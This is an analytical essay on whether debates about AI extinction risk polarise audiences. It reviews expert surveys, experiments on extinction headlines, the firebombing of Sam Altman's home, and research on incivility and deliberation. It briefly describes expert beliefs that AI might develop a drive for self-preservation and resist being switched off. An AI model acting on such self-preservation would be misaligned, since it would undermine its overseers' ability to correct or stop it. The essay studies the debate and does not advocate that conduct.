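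Some of the labels are debatable. The models classed the question of whether past experience with technology applies to extinction as factual, but it could also be about cause and effect, or about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types include no separate category for disputes over evidence. When Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions, he was objecting to a way of reasoning. The podcast analysis could easily miss this kind of objection, which is close to what Rosenberg and colleagues found underlying the forecasts.

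The podcast analysis could also understate disagreement about values, because guests left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them. The guests all come from a single podcast whose host likes to discuss science and technology. Interviews with trade unionists or clergy might have produced a different mix.

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The collaboration offers some support for this, but its central question was how likely a catastrophe is, and values have little bearing on that. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

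### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, Field found that beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they think others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

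Many of these experts knew little about AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as resources and their own survival. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% thought people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

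Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, but unfamiliarity does not explain why informed people disagree. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly related to whether people thought others overstated the risk (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read the arguments, discussed them for weeks and could explain them, but still gave a median estimate of 0.12%.

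Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts to read. Three warned about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The two sets of beliefs don't necessarily mean that there are two camps, because the correlations Field found between answers can also appear when most people are somewhere in the middle. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the experts' average was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half had chosen 1 and half 5, and 1.41 if they had spread evenly over all five answers. The experts were therefore not gathered at the extremes,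 though they could still have split more mildly between 2 and 4.

Views also overlapped considerably. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been the most likely to reply.

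### A stalemate is not polarisation

The groups in the adversarial collaboration ended far apart because the organisers had chosen people who started far apart. The gap between their medians fell from 24.9 points to 19.9, so by this measure eight weeks of argument did not polarise them, even if outside events caused much of the fall. There is also little sign that dislike grew. At the end, seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and four people in all were dissatisfied. The moderators had to step in a few times when discussions became combative. Nobody asked participants at the start how satisfied they were with the other group, so any change in feeling is unknown.

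An audience might react differently from these participants, who had firm opinions and had chosen to spend weeks with their opponents. At Harvard, newcomers to the subject changed their estimates much more than the self-described experts did, so a debate may change listeners' minds even if neither speaker's view changes.

If the speakers disagree about forecasts and not values, listeners need not see either side as wicked, since both want humanity to survive. Koçak and colleagues also see more room for progress than in disputes over values, because people can revise forecasts as evidence comes in. That hope is limited for extinction by 2100, since even answering the best question for resolving the disagreement would barely narrow the typical gap between forecasts by 2030.

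Values and forecasts are also hard to separate in practice. In Field's survey, experts who wanted society to soon build AI more capable than the best human scientists tended to agree that people could always switch it off, while those who wanted it never to be built tended to disagree. The first group may have wanted it built because they believed people could switch it off, or they may have believed this because they wanted it built.

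A listener who trusts both sides equally can combine their estimates in more than one way. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine Blake and Yael's forecasts of the test result, gives 1.7%. The first answer is about six times the second, and neither speaker's arguments settle which method to use.

Many listeners will probably decide whom to trust rather than judge the arguments themselves. The participants, who had weeks to examine the arguments, still said they would learn most from seeing experts like themselves change their minds. An audience has an hour or two and cannot check a forecast for 2100, so it has even more reason to rely on the speaker who seems credible. People who trust different kinds of expert could then leave the same debate further apart, even though they want the same outcome.

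## Does the dispute set people with different worries about AI against one another?

People who put AI's present harms first and people who fear extinction both want to restrain AI companies, so they could be allies. But they could also end up competing for the attention of the public and lawmakers.

### The distraction charge

Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made after meeting President Biden in 2023 toothless, and say the companies justify such posturing with pseudoscientific research reports that "misdirect regulatory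 attention to imaginary scenarios". In a June 2023 editorial, the journal Nature similarly called on people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023).

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain how companies might gain from talk of existential risk. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It can also justify rules that burden smaller competitors, and it moves the conversation away from copyright, privacy and pay. A warning that benefits a company may still be correct.

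*Big Bang, Low Bar*, whose author was academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both existential risks and present harms, and the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For this to be true, politicians must be focusing on future dangers because of such talk, and that focus must take attention away from present harms. The paper finds the charge largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown.

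People who worry about existential risk and those with other worries about AI may have reason to support the same measures. Bristow and colleagues note that both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, so a law that held companies accountable for their systems could address both sets of worries.

The answer depends largely on whether the total amount of attention to AI is fixed. Suppose a legislative committee spends ten hours a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. If warnings of extinction lead it to spend twenty hours, split equally between extinction and present harms, present harms get ten hours, although their share falls from 80% to 50%. If the total stays at ten hours and is split equally, they get five.

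### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran online experiments in 2024 with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's described present harms such as bias, and the third's described AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

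Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

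| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 in February remained statistically significant, though the fall of 0.42 in May came very close.

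The fall in the May experiment is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments. But in the June experiment, which had more participants, scores on the same scale rose slightly. The reported significance level implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

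People also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of present harms and catastrophes about the same, even though the question told them to assume that each had happened. Some may not have taken the question literally, so small differences on these scales deserve caution.

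Hanna and Bender could still object that concern about present harms declined relative to concern about catastrophe. In February, concern about AI's capacity for catastrophe rose by 0.28 points and concern about its capacity for present harm rose by 0.18, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.10. A person can rate both as serious, but a government with one bill to pass may have to choose between them.

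The experiments tested messages about AI, but none of those messages showed one camp attacking the other, or a speaker calling bias trivial compared with extinction. Seeing such an attack might have led people to take sides in a way that a headline about rogue AI does not.

### Lawmakers and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

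The record from 2023, when warnings of extinction first became prominent, is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years.

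California's SB 53 seems to be a better example for the critics, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination. But a legislature can address discrimination in a separate law, and SB 53 might not have passed if it had covered everything. Researchers cannot run a randomised experiment on how hearing about extinction affects legislatures, so this kind of evidence will always allow several explanations.

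### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two opposing camps is part of the problem. In the stereotypes they describe, people in the "Ethics" camp care about inequality, see the causes as social and dismiss recent AI progress as hype, while people in the "Alignment" camp care about extinction, see the problem as technical and believe the hype.

Some of the differences are real. People close to the Alignment stereotype generally expect that somebody will eventually build AI that nobody can control, while people close to the Ethics stereotype think the risk of this is negligible or that it is impossible in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. The first group wants to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the second gives priority to those who are already worst off. But both groups support many of the same policies and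 believe that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously.

The stereotypes also leave out many people, such as accelerationists, security professionals and open-source developers. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies benefit from talk of extinction, and whether freely available models are dangerous. Five yes-or-no questions like these allow 32 combinations of answers, and the two stereotypes cover only two of them. People may not be spread across all 32, though, because someone's answer to one question may predict the rest.

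Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling. If people sort themselves into two mutually exclusive groups, fewer can act as "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something. Adams came close to this role in London by telling Stilgoe that evaluations could serve both ethics and safety.

Later work supports parts of this argument. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's ratings of existential and present risks formed two separate statistical factors, which suggests that the two worries are not opposite ends of one scale. The views of the AI experts in Field's survey also overlapped considerably. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that the AI safety field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

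Researchers' working relationships look more divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted keywords, such as those typical of work on fairness or alignment, and classed 45% of the papers as purely about safety, 46% as purely about ethics and 9.5% as mixed. Among co-authors, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about 51% if the same people had teamed up regardless of field. Just 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields.

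However, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The collaboration percentages are consistent if every collaboration is between two people classed as safety, two classed as ethics, or one of each. In that case, researchers with mixed records must have been left out or assigned to one side, so the 83% is weak evidence about them. The "mixed" category is broad, though, because a single keyword from the other field was enough to qualify.

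Separate careers are also not the same as hostility. Chemists and historians seldom write papers together, and nobody concludes that they dislike each other.

Evidence of hostility is mostly anecdotal. Bristow and colleagues collected insults from both sides. Critics of Alignment have called its concerns a fetish and a religion, while some of its members have dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues" or gloated over their own media coverage. Bristow and colleagues withheld many of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't check how typical these remarks are. They also believe that news and social media exaggerate the conflict. To test this, a researcher would have to count the hostile messages in a random sample of what members of each group write about the other, because a collection of insults doesn't show what share of messages are hostile.

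### Persuading people without mobilising them

Some people who fear extinction now advise against talking about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced a public movement and probably won't. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

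In a test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend campaigning on harms that affect people's own lives, to create public demand for regulation that also reduces the larger risks.

The 1983 television film The Day After is an awkward case for them, because nuclear war is also an existential threat and they credit the film with changing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They reply that the public knew about Hiroshima and that many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any successful warning can be linked to some past experience.

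Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications, so they know how campaigns are run but also have a professional interest in the idea that better messages would help. Their test measured responses to messages, not whether people later wrote to a politician or joined a protest. Its result is still compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can make people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without making them do anything about it.

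The paper appeared in November 2025. The following September, extinction became a central question in American politics when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The subject can evidently reach a wide public when it is in the news, though Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that a resignation is the kind of concrete story they recommend.

Their strategy could bring the two groups closer by getting them to campaign for the same things. It could equally make people who have spent years on child safety or workers' rights suspect that others are using their cause to advance a different one.

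### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to start another fire. Federal officials say he was carrying kerosene and a document that described a plan to kill Altman and mentioned humanity's "impending extinction" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis and called the incident a property crime at most (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, CNN, 2026). In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

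The argument over blame began within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, said some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a polemical newsletter article, accepts that prominent people who warn of extinction sincerely condemned the attack, but argues that their logic leads to violence because a large enough threat seems to justify almost any response.

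That argument also depends on violence reducing the threat. If violence would make things worse, for example by discrediting everyone who gives the same warning, then higher stakes strengthen the case against it. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thinks nothing would hurt the cause more. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told CNN that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates look more credible, so the effect on a cause is uncertain. But Mowshowitz would condemn violence even if it worked.

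Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes a more careful case for a link between apocalyptic rhetoric and violence, arguing that people who believe the end is near may tolerate more risk and support more extreme action. Abrams applies this to technology executives as well as activists, and quotes Altman telling senators that the industry could do significant harm to the world. By contrast, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* argues that if the executives' warnings were honest, the public should be expected to react with (non-violent) alarm, and that it is unclear what toning down the rhetoric would mean. In a blog post after the attack on his home, Altman asked for calmer rhetoric but called people's fear "justified", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026).

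The two sides agree more about what causes violence than about who is to blame for it. Mowshowitz concedes that it will become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a non-profit that recruits people to work on AI risk, said the safety community was not to blame but must actively prevent radicalisation. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, holds that nobody is morally responsible for violence they neither espoused nor meant to encourage, but that it is legitimate to ask which kinds of speech make it more likely. He also suggests another cause, the perception that rich and powerful people are blocking regulation through ordinary politics.

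### What one attack can show

The case shows that the fear of radicalisation is not purely hypothetical, but it cannot show how much warnings of extinction contributed, because nobody knows what the accused would have done without them. Mowshowitz notes that political violence in America has been rising on many issues and across both parties, which AI cannot explain. Days before the attack, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that objected to data centres but didn't mention extinction. Threats have also come from the other direction. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

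Experiments can't settle this question either, because their samples are too small to detect rare effects. If Hoes and Gilardi's four groups were equal in size, about 2,700 participants read the extinction headlines. If such headlines drove one reader in a million to violence, the chance of having even one such person in the sample would be about 0.3%. A message can therefore barely change the average reader's attitudes and still be dangerous in rare cases.

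The attack is even weaker evidence about open debate, because warnings differ from debates. The accused had spent time in online forums on AI risk, where the people who challenged him were mostly moderators. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages on the public server of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt advanced AI development, and received a warning for one of them. Another group, Stop AI, said he stopped posting on its forum after learning that talk of violence would get him banned. PauseAI argues that peaceful channels for fears about AI make lone violence less likely, which is plausible but equally unproven.

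The quarrel that followed is better evidence about hostility, because public figures blamed a whole group for what one man had allegedly done. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to lumping all critics of AI together as "doomers", apparently in response to Lehane. Wolfe later read Lehane's full remarks and said they gave a better impression than the excerpts, so part of the disagreement came from a shortened quotation.

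Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member, debated Steven Balik, an investor, that week on whether Yudkowsky had called for violence in a 2023 article. Yudkowsky had proposed an international treaty against advanced AI that governments would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Shapira argued that enforcing a treaty is not incitement. After the two agreed on part of the substance, Balik still defended calling Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", saying he would use that word if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes. Research on incivility can test whether insults of this kind divide listeners.

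## Does the form of a debate decide whether it divides its audience?

### Rudeness on screen

*Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition* (Mutz, 2007) tested whether rudeness makes viewers respect the other side less. Actors playing two candidates for Congress held a discussion on a mock television programme. They made the same arguments in every version, but were polite in some and, in others, interrupted, raised their voices and rolled their eyes. Mutz also showed some viewers the speakers from a distance and others close-ups of their faces.

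Watching the debate made people more aware of the reasons behind views they opposed. But when the candidates were rude and the camera was close, viewers regarded the opposing case as less legitimate. The arguments stayed the same, so this difference must have come from the candidates' behaviour and the camerawork.

Rudeness can also alienate a speaker's allies. In *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De)Polarizes the Electorate*, Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues (2019) found that rudeness on a channel favouring the other party made viewers more hostile towards that party, but rudeness on a channel favouring their own party made them feel less warmly towards their own side.

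Some of these findings should carry over to debates about AI, because anyone can notice that a speaker is rude. But the viewers in these experiments had mostly taken a side already. A newcomer to AI risk may not have taken one, and may dislike the ruder speaker without disliking everyone who shares that speaker's opinion.

### Evidence that contradicts people's views

Even a polite debate could divide its audience if people accept only the evidence that suits them. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The researchers varied which study design was paired with which result. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more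 convincing, and after reading both, they said they held their original view more strongly.

However, this result relied on the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. When Miller and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment for *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, people again said they had become more extreme, but their opinions before and after showed little sign of it. The original study also had no comparison group, because everyone received the same mixture of evidence.

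In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock report three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, that randomly varied which evidence people saw. They found no backlash, meaning that unwelcome evidence did not push people further towards their original view. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock reports the same pattern across many more experiments, with people on opposite sides usually moving in the same direction and by similar amounts.

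The similar amounts matter as much as the direction, because a debate can polarise people without any backlash. Suppose the arguments for extinction risk raise a worried listener's estimate by 4 points and a sceptical listener's by 2, while the arguments against lower the worried listener's estimate by 2 and the sceptic's by 4. After hearing both sides, the worried listener is up 2 points and the sceptic is down 2. The gap between them has grown by 4 points, even though every argument moved both listeners in the direction its speaker intended. If both listeners react equally to each argument, the gap stays the same.

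The best-known evidence that hearing the other side can backfire comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail and colleagues, 2018). Bail and colleagues recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by roughly 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations depending on how much attention they paid to it. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

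For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) ran a larger experiment with more than 37,000 Facebook users, randomly offering participants subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side, however, had no measurable effect on people's political opinions, and it slightly reduced their dislike of the other party. The results may differ because Bail and colleagues' participants saw many messages from partisan figures, while Levy's saw posts from news outlets. If so, a debate's effect depends partly on whether listeners see the speaker as an opponent or as a source of information.

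Election debates are both an exchange of arguments and a contest between candidates. Warner and McKinney (2013), in *To Unite and Divide*, surveyed viewers before and after American presidential debates and found that the gap between their ratings of the two candidates grew. By this measure, a viewer whose ratings move from 55 and 50 to 65 and 45 has become more polarised, because the gap has grown from 5 points to 20, but the viewer may hold the same opinions on policy as before. Viewers of an election debate also have to choose a candidate, and most belong to or lean towards a party, whereas people watching scientists argue about extinction do not have to choose between them.

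### What deliberation can do

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefings. The participants then talk in small moderated groups, question experts and retake the survey. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, the aim is to find out what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

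*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the method with 523 registered voters, who spent a long weekend in Dallas in 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. Republican and Democratic participants moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's rating of the other also rose by more than ten points out of 100.

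These effects are large, and the comparison group makes it hard to attribute them to events in the news. But the experiment compared attending the whole weekend with not attending, so the effects could have come from the moderators, the briefings, the experts or four days with strangers from the other party. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a moderated conversation would work on an audience that only watched it.

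*DeliberationBench* also notes that deliberation has produced this convergence on complicated policy questions, not on symbolic ones tied to people's identities. AI regulation is still mostly a complicated policy question, so it is a promising subject for deliberation.

The method also has critics. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants choose from a limited set of options, and that their final opinions represent a hypothetical public that has had time to study the issue. Some sociologists object to polling in general because whoever writes the questions chooses how to frame them. For example, an organiser who asks about biased hiring software will learn little about participants' views on losing control of AI, however well they deliberate.

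### Deliberation about AI

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Norwegian deliberative poll, with a comparison group, about three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, helping people on welfare into work, and deciding who gets parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses overall after learning more about them. This result shows a change in average opinion, not whether people's opinions moved closer together. Fishkin was one of the researchers, so the study isn't an independent test of the method.

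At an event run through vTaiwan, an open consultation process in Taiwan, participants rated five statements about how to govern AI before and after discussing them, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) concludes that deliberation reduced polarisation and built consensus. Its "polarisation index" is the standard deviation of the ratings after discussion divided by the standard deviation before, so a result below 1 means that opinions converged.

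The "consensus index" in the same analysis is 1/(1 + standard deviation). If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.8, the polarisation index is 0.8 and the consensus index rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Both indices are calculated from the standard deviation, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Neither measures whether participants' feelings about one another changed.

A US deliberative poll on AI policy in October 2025 had 202 participants from across the country and another 52 from Colorado, plus comparison groups. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll dealt with proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI such as ChatGPT. The Colorado group was too small for precise conclusions, because chance alone can move its percentages by about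 14 points in either direction, compared with 7 points for the national group.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the lab's other AI events, which have covered generative AI, AI agents and the use of AI to protect the reliability of information. None was about extinction. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 came closest to a public deliberation on that subject, but its participants were experts and forecasters, not a sample of the public.

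A deliberative poll on extinction would also need a balanced briefing, which would be hard to write when experts disagree so widely. A briefing that gives both camps equal space implies that they are similarly credible, while one that reports a survey average depends on which experts the survey reached. It would be easier to brief people on policies such as audits or emergency powers to stop a model, because the options are concrete and both camps can explain what they would do.

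### Listeners without a settled view

Most of the evidence for division comes from people who had already taken a side. Lord and colleagues chose students with firm opinions, and Bail and colleagues chose Democrats and Republicans. Many people who hear a debate about AI extinction have neither a firm opinion nor a party line. They have less reason to discount one speaker's evidence, so Guess and Coppock's finding is the better guide to how they will react. The Harvard survey is compatible with this, since people's initial estimates did not significantly predict whether they changed them.

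People who have spent years warning about extinction, or years dismissing the risk, resemble the students Lord and colleagues studied more than newcomers do. The same debate could bring newcomers closer together without narrowing the gap between committed listeners.

Deliberation may also affect people differently when they are new to a subject. Democrats and Republicans could converge in Dallas because they started far apart. But suppose ten people who know nothing about AI all put the risk of extinction at 50%, because it is the middle of the scale. After a weekend of careful discussion, five settle on 20% and five on 80%. The standard deviation has risen from 0 to 30 points, although everyone now has a considered opinion and there may be no hostility between them. Researchers studying deliberation on extinction would therefore need to measure how confident people were beforehand, or they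 might mistake learning for polarisation.

### How the formats differ

AI disputes take several forms, including staged debates, contests between one person and many challengers, long conversations and exchanges of letters. Liron Shapira hosted a long conversation with Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, as well as the Berkeley event where the audience could replace the challengers. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued by open letter in the autumn of 2026.

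| Form | Example | Time to make a case | Who decides when to stop | Audience opinion measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged debate | Toronto, 2023 | Six-minute openings, then about 40 minutes of discussion | The moderator | Yes, as totals |
| One against many | Berkeley, 2026 | Two or three minutes for some challengers | Half the audience | No |
| Conversation | Shapira and Casper | About 100 minutes | The host | No |
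| Letters | Pinker and Alexander | 8 and 52 minutes' reading for Pinker's two letters | The writers | No |

Nobody randomly assigned people to these forms of debate, and each form attracted different speakers and listeners. The comparison therefore has to rely on what happened in the exchanges.

At the Berkeley event, each of Shapira's three claims got 15 minutes, and a challenger had to leave once half the audience had raised flags. The first claim was that "godlike" AI is coming soon. The first challenger, Igor, argued that training it might take more electricity than the Earth can supply, and did not expect it before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 was soon. The audience then flagged Igor out, less than three minutes after he had started. The two had just discovered that they disagreed much less than they had thought, but had no time to work out what they still disagreed about.

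A later challenger began by asking what "soon" meant. Shapira said within ten years, but would still call 2050 "pretty soon". By that definition, some people who had queued to oppose the claim might have agreed with it. One advantage of the format over a two-team debate is that listeners hear several objections and can see that the challengers don't all share one view. The second challenger, for instance, suggested that warnings like Shapira's might slow AI down and make it safer.

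Organisers can also create a disagreement by assigning people to sides. In April 2024, Jubilee, the company that invented the format Shapira copied, invited him to represent the "anti-AI" side in a group discussion. Shapira calls himself a lifelong techno-optimist and told the group that life would be amazing until AI went out of control. When his opponents described cures for diseases and new sources of energy, he agreed that both were possible if AI shared human values. A viewer who relied on the labels would have expected a dispute over whether technology is good, but that was not what divided the participants.

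Longer conversations give people time to discover where they agree and disagree. Casper is relatively unworried about AI wiping out humanity but fears that a few companies will gain too much power. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he and Shapira agree that slowing AI development would make the world safer, and Casper supports a pause. But he also wants less alignment research, because he objects to superintelligent systems that follow their creators' goals, while Shapira thinks alignment teams are doing too little. In a staged debate, whether the audience saw a conflict would depend on the motion, since the two would oppose each other on extinction and alignment research but agree on a pause.

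Reaching agreement in a conversation doesn't always improve how the participants feel about each other. During the talk about violence with Steven Balik, Shapira tried to state Balik's position back to him as well as a supporter would, an exercise known as an ideological Turing test. They found common ground after about 46 minutes. The argument over the word "esoterrorist" began about a minute later, according to the chapter list in Shapira's *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*.

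Shapira opened the published episode with that argument as a preview. The Casper episode also opens with a disagreement. Someone who hears only the first minute gets the conflict without the long discussion around it, so the audience may not experience the format the speakers took part in. Mutz's results suggest that a hostile clip, especially one filmed in close-up, could lower respect for the other side even if the full conversation would not.

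In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) give another reason not to expect too much of conversation. In their experiment, Democrats and Republicans who talked by video about their perfect day came to like the other party much more, but the effect had largely gone three months later. Conversations about what divided the parties did not produce the same improvement. The participants also talked with an opponent themselves, which is different from watching two other people do it.

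### Pinker's refusal to debate

On 20 September 2026, Alexander publicly challenged Pinker to a debate. He said Pinker had called people who fear AI "paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. According to Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Alexander also proposed a wager of $5,000 against $1,000. Many podcasters and debating societies offered to host the debate.

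Pinker (2026), who declined a formal debate, calls debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argues that they reduce a complex issue to two options, favour speakers with clever put-downs and bring out people's desire to dominate, and that their results depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and recalls that Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not find the debate edifying.

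The evidence supports some of these reasons better than others. The Toronto debate supports the first, since its yes-or-no motion covered several different questions, as Byrnes complained. It also supports the last, because the audience's starting balance affects which side gains votes, so the outcome of a bet on persuasion would have depended partly on who bought tickets. Mutz's experiment only partly supports the worry about put-downs. Rudeness lowered respect for opponents, but the actors could make the same arguments politely, and a moderator can insist that speakers do so.

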